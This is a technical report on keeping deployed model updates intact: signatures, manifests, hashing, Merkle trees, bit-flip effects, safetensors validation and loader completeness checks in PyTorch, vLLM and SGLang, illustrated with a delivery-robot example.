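# Protecting model updates against corruption and tampering in deployed systems

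## What a model update contains and how it can go wrong

A model update is a new version of all or part of a machine-learning model for a system already in use. Cars, robots, small computers far from any data centre and large AI servers all receive such updates. In this report, the publisher is the party that builds and releases an update, and the device is the system that receives and runs it, even if that system is a rack of servers. Vehicles use on-board models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, counting passengers and sensing road anomalies, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works on attacks and defences.

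A delivery robot that travels on pavements might use a vision model to tell people, kerbs and parked bicycles apart. Its first model was trained mostly on dry summer streets, so in November the publisher sends a version trained on snow and wet tarmac. Before the robot uses the new version, the update could be damaged or arrive incomplete, an older version could take its place, or someone could alter it before it reaches the robot.

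### The parts of an update

Most of the bytes in a model update are weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model computes. They are stored in one or more files called a checkpoint, which ranges from a few megabytes for a small vision model to about a terabyte for some of the largest language models.

A model's weights need other files to run. A configuration file specifies the number and size of the network's layers. Preprocessing code converts a camera image into the numbers the network expects by resizing it, scaling its brightness and putting the colour channels in a fixed order. In a language model, a tokenizer converts text into numbered pieces, and a chat template adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's. An update may also include an adapter (a small set of extra weights that modifies a model already on the device), the settings for converting the weights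 to the number format of the device's chip, and the runtime code that does the arithmetic.

Errors in the smaller parts of an update can make the network's results wrong. If an update swaps red and blue in the robot's preprocessing, the network still runs, but it receives images in which red bricks are blue. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a system for training language models, reports a similar problem with text. Message parsing, tool calls and the chat template can each change how text becomes tokens, and a single such change breaks the match between what the model produced and what the training program receives, without raising an error.

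People often sign a model's weights but not its templates and configuration files, because they treat those files as something to edit freely. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that depends on this habit. Signing the whole bundle, and verifying all of it when the model runs, blocks the attack.

Conversion settings may be the least controlled part of a model update. Publishers usually train a model with fairly precise numbers and then quantize it, rounding the weights to shorter numbers so that the model fits a smaller machine. The result depends on the rounding recipe, the sample data used for calibration, and how the conversion program was compiled. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantized language models and found none that recorded the build environment. They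 then tried to recreate the converted files of four repositories that did disclose their other inputs. The published information alone reproduced none of the 4-bit files. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight target files came out identical to the last bit on ordinary PC processors. Most of these files could therefore be reproduced, but outsiders lacked the records to do so, and a signature on the original weights did not cover the converted file that people actually ran.

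### Full updates, adapters and delta updates

A full update replaces every weight. It is the simplest kind of update to reason about, because the result does not depend on what the device held before. It is also the slowest. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to transfer a trillion-weight checkpoint between two cloud regions at 87.5 minutes.

An adapter adds to the existing weights without changing them. In the common low-rank form, the device replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA in its computations, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner width is 16, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million in W. The publisher can withdraw an adapter without changing the base model. However, BA is a correction to the weights of one particular base model, so it does not suit a base with different weights.

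A delta update carries only the weights that changed, which the device applies to a known earlier version. Jiang and colleagues measured six language models during reinforcement learning and found that between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of the stored weights changed at each step. The adjustments to the rest were too small to survive rounding. This training method makes tiny adjustments, and retraining a vision model for snow could easily change far more of the weights. When few weights change, the saving is large. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives 14 GB for a full checkpoint of seven billion weights and about 108 MB for a delta, which take 280 and 2.2 seconds respectively to download on the same connection. In the paper's example, a receiver that has fallen out of sync fetches the full checkpoint and then nine deltas, which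 takes 315 seconds in all.

Edge devices also get partial updates. *EdgeSync* (2025), a system that retrains small vision models as light and weather change, sends only the retrained weights and keeps the frozen ones permanently in the device's graphics memory. The running model therefore combines new weights with weights that have been on the device for months. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some deployments combine models, adapters and prompt templates only at run time, so no single file contains everything that runs.

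### Hash, signature, key and manifest

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data. Changing any bit of the data changes the hash, so a device can check a received file by computing its hash and comparing it with the expected value. The hash does not identify who made the file, and anyone who alters the file can compute a new hash to go with it.

A signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and distributes the matching public key, which is installed on the robot at the factory. A program uses the private key to sign a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can then check that the private key's holder approved the data and that nobody has changed it since, but they can't use the public key to create a signature. Because checkpoints are large, signing tools hash the content first and sign the short hash, as *Sentry* (2025)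 describes.

A manifest lists an update's files and their hashes, along with facts such as the version and an expiry date. One signature on the manifest covers every file. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format of this kind from an industry foundation for open-source security. The format treats weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets as one verifiable unit.

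### Eight steps from publisher to running model

The robot's winter update passes through eight steps. Each offers its own opening to bad luck and to an attacker.

| Step | What happens | An accident | An attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The publisher trains the model and converts it for the robot's chip. | An engineer uses the conversion settings of an older chip. | An intruder changes the weights before anyone signs them. |
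| Sign | The publisher writes the manifest and signs it. | The script leaves the preprocessing file off the list. | Someone with a stolen private key signs a different model. |
| Distribute | The publisher copies the update to download servers. | One server keeps last month's copy of one file. | An intruder on a server offers an old signed release as the newest. |
| Receive | The robot downloads the update overnight. | The connection drops before the last file. | Someone on the network blocks the download, and the robot keeps a flawed model. |
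| Verify | The robot checks signature, hashes, version and compatibility. | A wrong clock makes the robot reject a good update. | An attacker sends a validly signed update for another type of robot. |
| Load | The loader reads the checkpoint and copies its weights into memory. | The loader skips weights whose names it does not recognise. | Someone with access to the robot swaps the file after the check. |
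| Activate | The robot starts using the new model. | The robot switches models but keeps the old list of object names. | An attacker makes the new model fail to start, so that the robot returns to a weaker version. |
| Run | The model labels what the cameras see. | A memory fault changes a weight. | A hostile program rewrites weights in memory. |

A signature protects a model only if a machine verifies it, and publishers have been quicker to sign models than operators have been to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how models reach AI servers, notes that the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue but that enforcement on the download path is still manual.

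The swap between verifying and loading is an old problem in ordinary software. *RFC 9124*, from the internet's main standards body, the IETF, lists threats to firmware (the software built into a device) and a countermeasure for each. One of these threats is the replacement of a file after it has been checked. According to the RFC, the attacker would probably need physical access. Many people have that access to a robot that spends its day alone on a pavement.

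### Five kinds of failure

Failed updates fall into five kinds, and passing the check for one of them is weak evidence about the rest.

Comparing hashes detects a damaged update, meaning one that has changed by accident. In an incomplete update, however, every file that arrived may match its hash while another file, or a block of weights in memory, is missing. The device therefore needs a full list of what the update should contain, and the loader has to report any weights it did not fill.

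An out-of-date update can be complete, uncorrupted and genuinely signed by the publisher. The Update Framework, a widely used design for securing software updates, describes a user who installs an obsolete version because nothing marks it as obsolete. An attacker can cause this deliberately by making a device install an older version (a rollback attack) or by hiding newer versions from it (a freeze attack). Comparing version numbers prevents a simple rollback, but it does not help a robot that has version 4 after months in storage, is offered version 6 and has no information about version 9. Manifests therefore also carry expiry dates.

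An outsider who alters an update can recompute all its hashes, so only a signature check can detect the change. The remaining kind of faulty update is one that the publisher approved but that still does harm, for example because of poisoned training data or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. Its hashes match, its version is the newest and its signature is real, so only a test of the model's behaviour might find the fault.

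An update meant for a different robot does not fit this scheme well, because it is undamaged, current and properly signed. It most resembles an incomplete update, since the device lacks parts that the update requires, and it needs a separate compatibility check.

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) sent nine hostile updates to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Checking the signature and hashes stopped three: one from an unknown signer and two with changed or mismatched files. The other six passed: an older version, a reissue of the current one, an expired one, one for an incompatible model and two that involved a withdrawn key. When they added checks of version, expiry, compatibility and key status, the device rejected all nine, and the median time to verify a good update rose from 4.53 to 4.55 milliseconds. A tenth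 update, validly signed but with false passages planted in it, passed both sets of checks. Of 30 questions that the system had answered correctly before this update, it then answered none correctly, and for 14 it gave the planted answer.

The tested updates contained documents and a search index for a language model to consult, but no weights, and both authors work for a company that develops software in this area. Neither point affects the result much, since a hash or a version number works the same way whatever the bytes mean. The assumptions behind the tests matter more, for example that an attacker cannot reset the device's record of its installed version and that the device uses the same bytes it verified.

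### What the attacker controls

It helps to sort attackers by what they hold, because each possession defeats different checks.

An attacker who controls the network can delay, block or replay updates, and can also change them in transit, though the signature exposes the changes. An attacker who controls the distribution server can also choose which signed files each device sees. Uptane, a standard for software updates in road vehicles, lists an attack called partial bundle installation, in which the vehicle accepts a valid set of updates and the attacker then blocks some of them. Uptane's *Threat Model* ranks blocking updates below attacks that make a vehicle's computers fail, and puts running software of the attacker's choosing at the top. In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) warn of attackers who replace a published model with a malicious one, and report that real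 attacks have already exploited some of the weaknesses in how open models reach their users.

An attacker who controls the device can wait until every check has passed and then change the file or the memory. An attacker who has the signing key can pass off any model as the publisher's. Keeping the key in special hardware is only a partial defense, according to the IETF document, because an intruder on a server allowed to request signatures from the hardware can request them too. Someone on the publisher's staff, or an intruder with a staff member's access, doesn't need the key, because they can change the model before the publisher signs it without knowing about the change.

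Delivery standards mostly do not cover this last attacker. Uptane assumes that an attacker may take over one of its two repositories and the keys stored there, but not both repositories, and it excludes tampering with the build system. The IETF concedes that when an attacker has compromised a trusted publisher, "the possibilities for defense are limited."

### Why a faulty model keeps running

The firmware standard assumes that a bad installation will be noticeable. According to the standard, an incorrectly installed image would likely stop the device from working, and a delta applied to the wrong earlier version would be unlikely to produce firmware that works but is vulnerable. This is reasonable for a program, which usually crashes when the processor reaches a garbled instruction or a jump to an invalid address.

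Weights are numbers, not instructions, so corrupting them usually doesn't stop a neural network from running. Each layer computes something like y = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W and b are weights and f is a fixed function. If W has the right shape, the layer usually produces an output even when the values are wrong. A typical classifier then turns its final scores z into probabilities with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which are positive and add up to one whether or not the scores are meaningful. A robot with wrong weights can therefore still report "kerb, 94 per cent". Some faults are easier to notice, because a matrix of the wrong shape raises an error and a wildly wrong weight can produce a number too large for the chip to hold.

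A delta contains only the changes between two versions, so it works as intended only on the version it was made for. Suppose the robot is running version 7 and applies the delta from version 8 to version 9, which overwrites one weight in a hundred. The resulting model is mostly version 7, and the robot will probably still drive, but nobody has tested that model, and the next delta will build on it. Jiang and colleagues warn that if an update in place breaks off halfway, it also leaves a mixture of old and new weights that matches neither version.

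A reviewer can find the line of source code that disables the brakes, but cannot find a harmful change by reading a model file of fifty million decimals. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compare ways of sending new knowledge to a device, and rate full weights, deltas and adapters as impossible for a human to audit. They offer no experiment to support this judgement, but it is hard to dispute. The robot's engineers therefore have to compare the bytes with a version they trust, or try the model on scenes where they already know the right answer.

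## Detecting damaged files with checksums and hashes

The robot's winter update can become corrupted even without an attacker. Comparing hashes reveals almost all such damage, provided the robot has the correct hash for the update and computes its own at the right time.

### Causes of damage

Files can change by accident both on the way to a device and after they arrive. *File Integrity Testing*, a guide from GridPP, Britain's computing network for particle physics, describes how files get truncated in transfer. In the most common case, a program creates the file but the transfer never starts, so the file is empty. Faulty memory corrupts data more subtly as they pass through it between the network and the disk, and a failing disk can damage a file that arrived intact.

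Some download programs reserve the full length of a file before the data arrive. If a robot's battery runs out halfway through such a download, the second half of the file may be all zeros. This damage is harder to notice than an empty file because the file is the right size and zero is a valid weight.

A device can also receive an undamaged file that belongs to a different build. Publishers split large checkpoints into several files, called shards, and one download server may still hold last week's third shard. That shard has the right length, and its tensors (blocks of numbers, such as one weight matrix) have the right names and shapes. But its layers were trained to work with last week's versions of the other layers, which the device no longer has.

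CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, measured how often disks return data that differs from what was written. According to StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007), a program wrote a 2 GB file to more than 3,000 computers every two hours for five weeks, read it back each time and found 500 errors on 100 machines. That schedule comes to about 2.5 petabytes. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data, also reports 500 errors on 100 machines but gives 97 petabytes over six months, so the error rate is uncertain.

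In StorageMojo's account, 80 per cent of the disk errors were damaged regions of 64 KB, while single wrong bits and whole 512-byte sectors made up 10 per cent each. The 64 KB errors came from a bug in the disks' firmware that appeared with one make of controller card, and CERN fixed it by updating 3,000 drives. In a model with 16-bit weights, 64 KB is 32,768 weights, or eight complete rows of a matrix 4,096 wide. A fleet of identical robots could share a bug like this, so damage to one robot's file is not always isolated.

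*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* also cites a study of 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months. The study found more than 400,000 cases where stored data did not match its checksum, a short value that a system keeps to detect accidental changes. The disk controller missed about 30,000 of these, and the system found them only when it reread the disks to check for errors. These figures are for disk drives in large storage systems, and a robot with flash memory will have different rates.

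### What one wrong bit does to a weight

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number e, and seven fraction bits that form a whole number f. An ordinary value in this format is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128).

A weight of 2⁻⁶, or about 0.0156, has an exponent field of 121 (01111001 in binary) and a fraction field of zero. The effect of one wrong bit depends almost entirely on its position.

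| Bit that flips | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.0156 | Same size, opposite sign |
| Top exponent bit | 2¹²², about 5 × 10³⁶ | 2¹²⁸ times larger |
| Second exponent bit | 2⁻⁷⁰, about 8 × 10⁻²² | Effectively zero |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078 | Half as large |
| Top fraction bit | 0.0234 | 50 per cent larger |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0157 | 0.8 per cent larger |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight with an absolute value below 2, which covers nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping that bit therefore makes a small weight enormous. The largest number bfloat16 can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and multiplying the damaged weight by an input of 64 is enough to exceed that limit and produce infinity. The robot's engineers would probably notice, because the detector would output nonsense for every image.

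A failed checksum or hash comparison is reason enough to reject the whole update, even though the damage may be harmless. A single flipped bit can change one weight among millions by only 0.8 per cent, which will probably never alter a label, and rounding weights to shorter numbers causes changes of that size all the time. But the comparison doesn't show whether one bit is wrong or 64 KB, and downloading the file again is less trouble than discovering the damage once the system is in use.

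### Checksums and SHA-256

The simplest useful checks work like taking the remainder in a division. Dividing 7,358 by 97 leaves a remainder of 83. If someone miscopies the number as 7,368, the remainder becomes 93, which reveals the mistake. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) does the same with binary data. It treats the data as a polynomial whose coefficients are zeros and ones, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder. A 32-bit CRC has 2³² possible values, so it misses heavy random damage about once in 4.3 billion cases.

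CRC-32 does better against the errors that hardware tends to make. Partridge (2020) notes that it catches any single error shorter than 32 bits, and any two wrong bits within a 2,048-bit stretch. He also warns that some errors may get through if there are enough of them, and cites a study of fast Wi-Fi in which error rates reached 34 per cent. If a third of all packets were damaged at random, CRC-32 would miss a damaged packet about once in every 13 billion packets sent. At 1,500 bytes per packet, that is about 19 terabytes, or roughly the total downloaded when ten thousand robots each fetch a 2 GB update.

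TCP, the protocol that carries most file downloads, adds a weaker check, a 16-bit checksum on each packet. Matta and Syrotiuk's *Design and Modeling of a New File Transfer Architecture* reports that between one in 16 million and one in 10 billion packets has an error that escapes this checksum. A 16 GiB checkpoint needs about 12 million packets, so about half of all downloads would contain an undetected error at the higher rate, and one in 850 at the lower rate. Alhussen (2021) cites an undetected error rate of 5 per cent for file transfers on a 100-gigabit-per-second network.

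Those rates overstate the danger to an ordinary model download today, because encrypted connections attach a cryptographic check to each piece of data and close if a check fails. But they can't detect a bad copy on the server or a fault in the robot's own memory or disk, so the device still needs to check the file as a whole.

A CRC could serve for that if accidents were the only concern. It fails against an attacker because it is designed to detect changes made without regard to the CRC. In the decimal example, adding 97 to the number leaves the remainder at 83. In the binary version, flipping a given set of bits always alters the CRC in the same way, whatever the rest of the file contains, so an attacker can make a second change that cancels the first one's effect on the CRC. Detecting deliberate changes requires a function without such regularities.

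SHA-256 is the usual choice. It pads the data and splits it into 64-byte blocks. A compression function then mixes the first block with a fixed starting value, mixes the second block with the result, and so on to the end. The last result is the 32-byte hash. The chance that random damage leaves the hash unchanged is one in 2²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷.

Three properties describe its strength against deliberate attack:

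- Preimage resistance: given only a hash, nobody can feasibly find data that produce it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a particular file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files that share a hash, even when free to choose both.

Preimage resistance matters little for updates, since an attacker usually has the file already. To replace a published update undetected, an outsider must make a different file with the same hash, and second-preimage resistance prevents that. With SHA-256, the search would take more than 2²⁰⁰ attempts even for a very large file. A collision is easier to find, at about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because the attacker can choose both files.

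The hash function used for an update always needs second-preimage resistance, and it also needs collision resistance if an outsider supplies any part of the update. Suppose a contractor delivers an adapter for the robot's vision model. If the hash function were weak against collisions, the contractor could prepare a harmless adapter and a harmful one with the same hash, let the publisher test and approve the harmless one, and substitute the harmful one later. MD5, an older hash function, is unsuitable because researchers have been able to produce collisions for it since 2004, although nobody has published a practical way to find a second preimage.

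### Checking one block at a time

SHA-256 processes a file's blocks in a fixed order, and each step needs the result of the one before. A 16 GiB file takes 268 million steps, and the device can't compare the hash with the expected value until the last step is done. A mismatch shows that something in the file is wrong, but not where.

A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, allows each part of the file to be checked separately. The publisher cuts the file into 4,096 blocks of 4 MiB and hashes each one. These hashes are the leaves of the tree. The publisher then joins the leaves in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 2,048 hashes, and repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains after twelve rounds. The root depends on every bit of the file, and it is the only value that the signed manifest has to contain.

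Suppose the robot has the root and has just received block 1,000. It hashes the block, joins the result with the neighbouring leaf's hash, which the server also sends, and hashes the two together. It then does the same with the hash of the neighbouring pair, and so on up the tree. After twelve rounds, the result should match the root. The proof consists of twelve 32-byte sibling hashes, or 384 bytes for a block of four million bytes. The robot does not have to trust the server, because a false sibling hash leads to the wrong root.

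The robot can therefore check each block as it arrives. If block 1,000 is bad, the robot discards that 4 MiB block and requests it again, perhaps from another server. Downloading the block again at 50 megabits per second takes about 0.7 seconds, compared with 46 minutes for the whole file. If the connection drops, the robot keeps the blocks it has already verified and continues from there.

A plain list of all 4,096 leaf hashes would serve much the same purpose as the tree. The list is 128 KiB, while separate proofs for every block total 1.5 MiB, so a list in the manifest is simpler and smaller for a device that downloads the entire file. The tree is better for a device that needs only some of the blocks, such as a server that loads a few layers of a model. The publisher and the device must use the same block size and handle a short last block the same way, or they will compute different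 roots for identical files. They should also hash leaves differently from joined pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a block of data.

Scientists already move very large files in chunks. *Globus service enhancements for exascale applications and facilities*, a paper on a file-transfer service for research centres, reports that splitting terabyte files this way speeds up both the transfer and the integrity check. The check still slows transfers. A mailing-list post, *The TCP and UDP checksum algorithm may soon need updating*, quotes a team that moved simulation data through Globus at 92.4 gigabits per second without end-to-end verification and at 72 with it.

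Even if a robot verifies blocks on arrival, its disk may store them incorrectly. Reading the file back immediately may not reveal the error. Arslan, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Reno, points out that a small file is often still in main memory, so the checking program reads the good copy there instead of the bad one on disk. A vision model of a few megabytes is small enough for this to happen. The robot should therefore compute the hash again when it loads the model, using the bytes that the loader reads.

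### Hashing large models on GPUs

Hashing at every start is no burden for the robot, since even a cheap processor can hash a few megabytes in well under a second. Large servers would benefit more from a faster method. They run models on GPUs, chips with thousands of small arithmetic units, and some load weights from storage directly into GPU memory. To hash the weights on the main processor, such a server would have to route them through it instead of loading them directly.

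*Sentry* hashes the weights after they reach the GPU. Many threads run in parallel, each hashing a block of 8,192 bytes, and further threads combine the results in a hash tree. The machine-learning library PyTorch scatters a model's layers around GPU memory, so one version of Sentry first copies them all into a single stretch, which doubles the memory the model needs. Another version uses a table of where each layer lies to hash the layers in place. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that takes up 8.6 GB in the tests, this second version needs only 54 MB extra.

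The in-place GPU version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the main processor. The lower figure is for SHA-256 on a small language model, and the higher one is for SHA3, a newer hash function, on GPT2-XL. The GPU's lead is smaller with SHA-256 because many processors have special instructions for it. Among the four GPUs tested, the largest speedup with SHA-256 was 52 times, on a data-centre GPU.

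These ratios somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because the comparison program on the main processor hashed each model in one sequential chain, although that processor had 64 cores. Part of the gain therefore comes from using a tree, and spreading a tree over the 64 cores would probably reduce it. Faster hashing also can't shorten the time spent loading data from storage, which took up to 84 per cent of the total in *Sentry*'s tests on training data. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, was far smaller than those for which hashing becomes a serious delay, and the GPU program runs only on NVIDIA hardware.

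*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from the chip maker Intel, describes how to hash models that exceed the GPU's memory. The program loads one chunk, hashes it, frees the space and loads the next, then builds the tree from the stored hashes. The paper focuses more on describing this design than on measuring it, and its estimates are hard to reconcile. It gives several minutes for hashing a 100 GB model on a main processor, but its estimate for a collection of 10,000 models implies about one minute or less. It also claims that hashing on the GPU takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but at its own figure of 32 GB per second for the link between main memory and the GPU, transferring each gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds. Its other claim, that the GPU reduces the time for 100 GB from minutes to seconds, is more plausible.

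Both papers note that after a small change to the model, a program needs to recompute only the affected branches of the tree. How much work this saves depends on where the changes fall. In the training runs that Jiang and colleagues measured, about one per cent of the weights changed at each step. A 4 MiB block holds about two million bfloat16 weights, so if the changes are spread evenly, every block contains about 20,000 changed weights and the program has to recompute the whole tree. It can recompute less when an update leaves entire layers unchanged, as when a publisher retrains only the last few.

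### What the safetensors format checks

Safetensors is a file format for model weights, developed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models. Its main purpose is to ensure that opening a weights file cannot run code, as opening a file in the older pickle format can. According to the format's documentation, *Safetensors*, a file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file contains the numbers themselves.

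The code that reads these files, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, rejects a file too short to contain its own header, and a header larger than 100 MB. Each tensor must begin at the byte where the previous one ended, so there can be no gaps or overlaps, and its size in bytes must match its shape and number type. The last tensor must end exactly where the file ends, so losing or adding a single byte causes an error. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) found that earlier code did not sufficiently compare the header with the size of the data, so someone could append material to a file.

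The format has no checksum. A truncated download fails to load, but a file whose second half is zeros loads without an error if its header is intact. So does an outdated shard from last week, or a file in which a weight has changed from 0.0156 to 5 × 10³⁶. According to the documentation, the library does not check the values, and a file may even contain infinities. Some mistakes in the header can also go undetected. If bfloat16 data are labeled as float16, their length is still correct because both formats use 16 bits. But float16 has fewer exponent bits, so the loader reads 0.0156 as 1.125 and misreads most other weights too.

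A publisher could write a hash into the header's optional notes, but the loader would not compare it with anything. The hash has to come from outside the file, and another program has to check the file against it.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the robot's file has the same bytes as the one used to compute the expected hash, but not who computed that hash or whether the file is current. The robot therefore also has to check the manifest's signature, version and expiry date.

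The weights may also have been wrong before anyone hashed them. Defective GPUs can silently make arithmetic errors during training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes looking for these errors by comparing hashes of the weights across copies of the model that should be identical. If nobody catches such an error before release, the publisher hashes the faulty weights and every robot confirms that it received them unchanged.

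A file's hash also covers only the stored bytes, so the robot may have the right file on its disk without running all of it.

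## Incomplete and mismatched loading

After the hash check, the loader still has to copy each block of numbers from the file to the right place in memory. If it skips a block, puts one in the wrong place or mixes in parts of another version, the robot runs the wrong model.

### How a loader misses a weight

The program first reads the configuration file and builds a model of the right size. It usually fills the model with small random numbers, as it would before training. Some programs skip the filling to save time, which leaves whatever bits were already in memory. The loader then opens the checkpoint. For each tensor in the file, it reads the name, finds the tensor with that name in the model and copies the numbers across, stopping at the end of the file.

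The loop visits only the tensors in the file, so it never reaches one that the file lacks. This can happen without an error or a warning in SGLang, a program that runs language models on servers, according to davegolland's proposed change to its code, *Add validation for missing model weights during checkpoint loading*. The model in the proposal's example has 25 layers, numbered 0 to 24. If the checkpoint has only layers 0 to 23, the loader fills those and reports success, while layer 24 keeps its random starting values.

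The output of the first 24 layers then passes through an untrained layer. In most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, so a layer with small random weights may only add a little noise. The model might still write fluent sentences but make more mistakes than it should.

Part of a model could be left without loaded weights if a publisher adds a layer but sends the new configuration with the old checkpoint. Renaming tensors has the same effect. If the file has a tensor called "blocks.24" and the model has one called "layers.24", the loader finds no match, and a lenient loader continues without loading it. A checkpoint can also lack the weights for a whole component. A post on Apple's developer forum, *MLXVLM factory fallback doesn't catch a vision_config-present-but-no-tower-weights checkpoint (Qwen3.5-9B)*, describes a model whose configuration declares a vision component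 but whose checkpoint has no weights for it. The user confirmed this by counting tensor names and found no vision tensors, while a similar model that handles images had 333.

A missing shard leaves gaps in every layer it held. A checkpoint split into several shards usually comes with an index, a small file that lists which shard holds each tensor. Comparing the index with the folder reveals a missing shard before loading starts, but it normally won't reveal a tensor that the publisher left out of the checkpoint, because the index will lack it too. vLLM, another program that runs language models on servers, also uses the index to skip surplus files, because some publishers supply the same weights twice, once in shards and once as a single file.

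### The completeness test

To find every gap, the loader has to start from the model's own list of tensors. Let R be the names of all the tensors the model requires, E the names that may legitimately be absent from the file, and L the names that the loader has filled. Loading is complete only if

R − E − L = ∅.

In words, no name remains after the loader removes the exceptions and everything it has filled. Suppose each layer in the SGLang example has 12 tensors and the model has three more outside the layers. R then has 25 × 12 + 3 = 303 names and L has 24 × 12 + 3 = 291. The 12 remaining names all belong to layer 24, so the error message identifies the layer that the loader did not fill.

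The loader can also list the tensors in the file that it did not use. A renamed layer with 12 tensors then shows up as 12 missing names and 12 unused ones, and having both lists makes the renaming easier to diagnose than having only one.

Each tensor must have the right shape and number format as well as the right name. A wrong shape usually raises an error, but a shape check can't detect that a square matrix has had its rows and columns exchanged. Number format errors are harder to notice. For example, a quantized checkpoint might store a weight of 0.0156 as the whole number 78, to be multiplied by a scale of 0.0002. If a loader copies the 78 into an ordinary 16-bit model and ignores the scale, the weight is 5,000 times too large.

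### Weights that may be absent

The difficult part of the test is E, the list of exceptions. Four kinds of tensor can be missing from the file, or from one machine's memory, in a valid model.

| Kind | Why the name is absent | What to check instead |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | The model uses one matrix in two places, and the file stores it once. | The shared matrix arrived. |
| Fused | The loader joins several matrices from the file into one block with a new name. | Every part of the block arrived. |
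| Computed | The program calculates the numbers itself, as with some tables of word positions. | The calculation ran. |
| Split | The model spans several GPUs, and each holds only some of the layers. | The GPUs' lists, taken together, cover the model. |

Missing weights can go undetected when a loader fuses several matrices into one. A language model's attention layers, which relate each word to the others, use three matrices called query, key and value. Many checkpoints store them separately, and the loader joins them so that the GPU can do one large multiplication instead of three small ones. If the loader marks the fused block as loaded when the first matrix arrives, it won't detect that the third is missing. Checking the number of values loaded, as well as the names, would reveal the problem. Three 4,096 by 4,096 matrices contain 50.3 million values, but only 33.6 million are loaded if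 the third is missing.

When a model is split across GPUs, each GPU's list of loaded weights is incomplete by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and an operator can spread these experts over several GPUs. vLLM can then skip reading the weights of other GPUs' experts from disk. As a result, a missing expert looks the same from any single GPU as an expert loaded elsewhere.

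A test that overlooks one of these exceptions rejects a good model. The developer can then either work out the exact exception or turn the error into a warning, which is much less work. Even davegolland, who lists the legitimate exceptions, proposes a check that only warns by default. But warnings are easy to miss, because a server may print thousands of lines as it starts, and nobody reads a delivery robot's log while it is on its way to a customer. An error is safer than a warning if the device still has a working older version.

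### PyTorch's strict option

PyTorch's standard loading function has tested for completeness for years. It is strict by default and raises an error if the names in the file and the model do not match, listing those missing from the file and those missing from the model. A programmer can turn this off with a single argument. The function then loads whatever matches and returns the two lists, which the calling program can ignore.

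One of PyTorch's older tools for training on several GPUs puts "module." in front of every name in the checkpoint, so none of the names match when an ordinary model loads the file. Strict loading stops the program when this happens, but with strict loading off, the function loads nothing and the program continues with random weights.

PyTorch still raises an error for mismatched shapes when strict loading is off. A change of number format raises no error whether strict loading is on or off, because PyTorch converts the values to the model's format as it copies them.

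Lenient loading is useful during training. If the robot's engineers add "snow shovel" to the list of objects, the new final layer has a different shape, so they might drop the old final layer from the checkpoint, load the rest and train the new one from scratch. This leniency becomes dangerous when the same line of code ends up in the robot's own loader, where it accepts any gap. A safer loader keeps the lenient setting but compares the returned lists with an exact list of permitted names, and stops if any other name appears.

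### Does vLLM have this test?

For ordinary models, vLLM has the test that davegolland proposes for SGLang, although he says it does not. *Weight loading in vLLM* (kylehh, 2025) already showed in June 2025 that the default loader lists the weights to load. The code in vLLM's documentation removes the weights that the loader reports having filled from the list of the model's weights, and raises an error naming any that remain.

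The claim holds by default for quantized models. vLLM runs the comparison automatically only if the model is unquantized and its loader reports which weights it filled, though an operator can turn the comparison on or off manually. Many deployed models are quantized, so the default excludes many models in use.

The test has also become looser for the models it does cover. An earlier version of vLLM's loader compared the two lists directly. The newer one first looks for layers that have a processing step after loading, and counts every weight in those layers as loaded. This is meant to ignore values such as quantization scales, which a checkpoint may legitimately lack. But the code checks only whether the step exists, so it can exempt unquantized layers too, and the test would not detect a large matrix missing from such a layer.

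How much of a model the test still covers therefore depends on how many of its layers have that step. An operator can check by deleting one layer from a copy of the checkpoint and seeing whether the program refuses to start. The same trial would show an SGLang operator whether the installed version includes a check like the one davegolland proposed.

### Updating a model while it runs

Some servers load new weights without restarting. Most of the software for this comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model generates answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high scores more likely. The answers often come from separate servers, which need the trainer's latest weights after every step or few steps. The trainer usually sends a large model's weights in several chunks.

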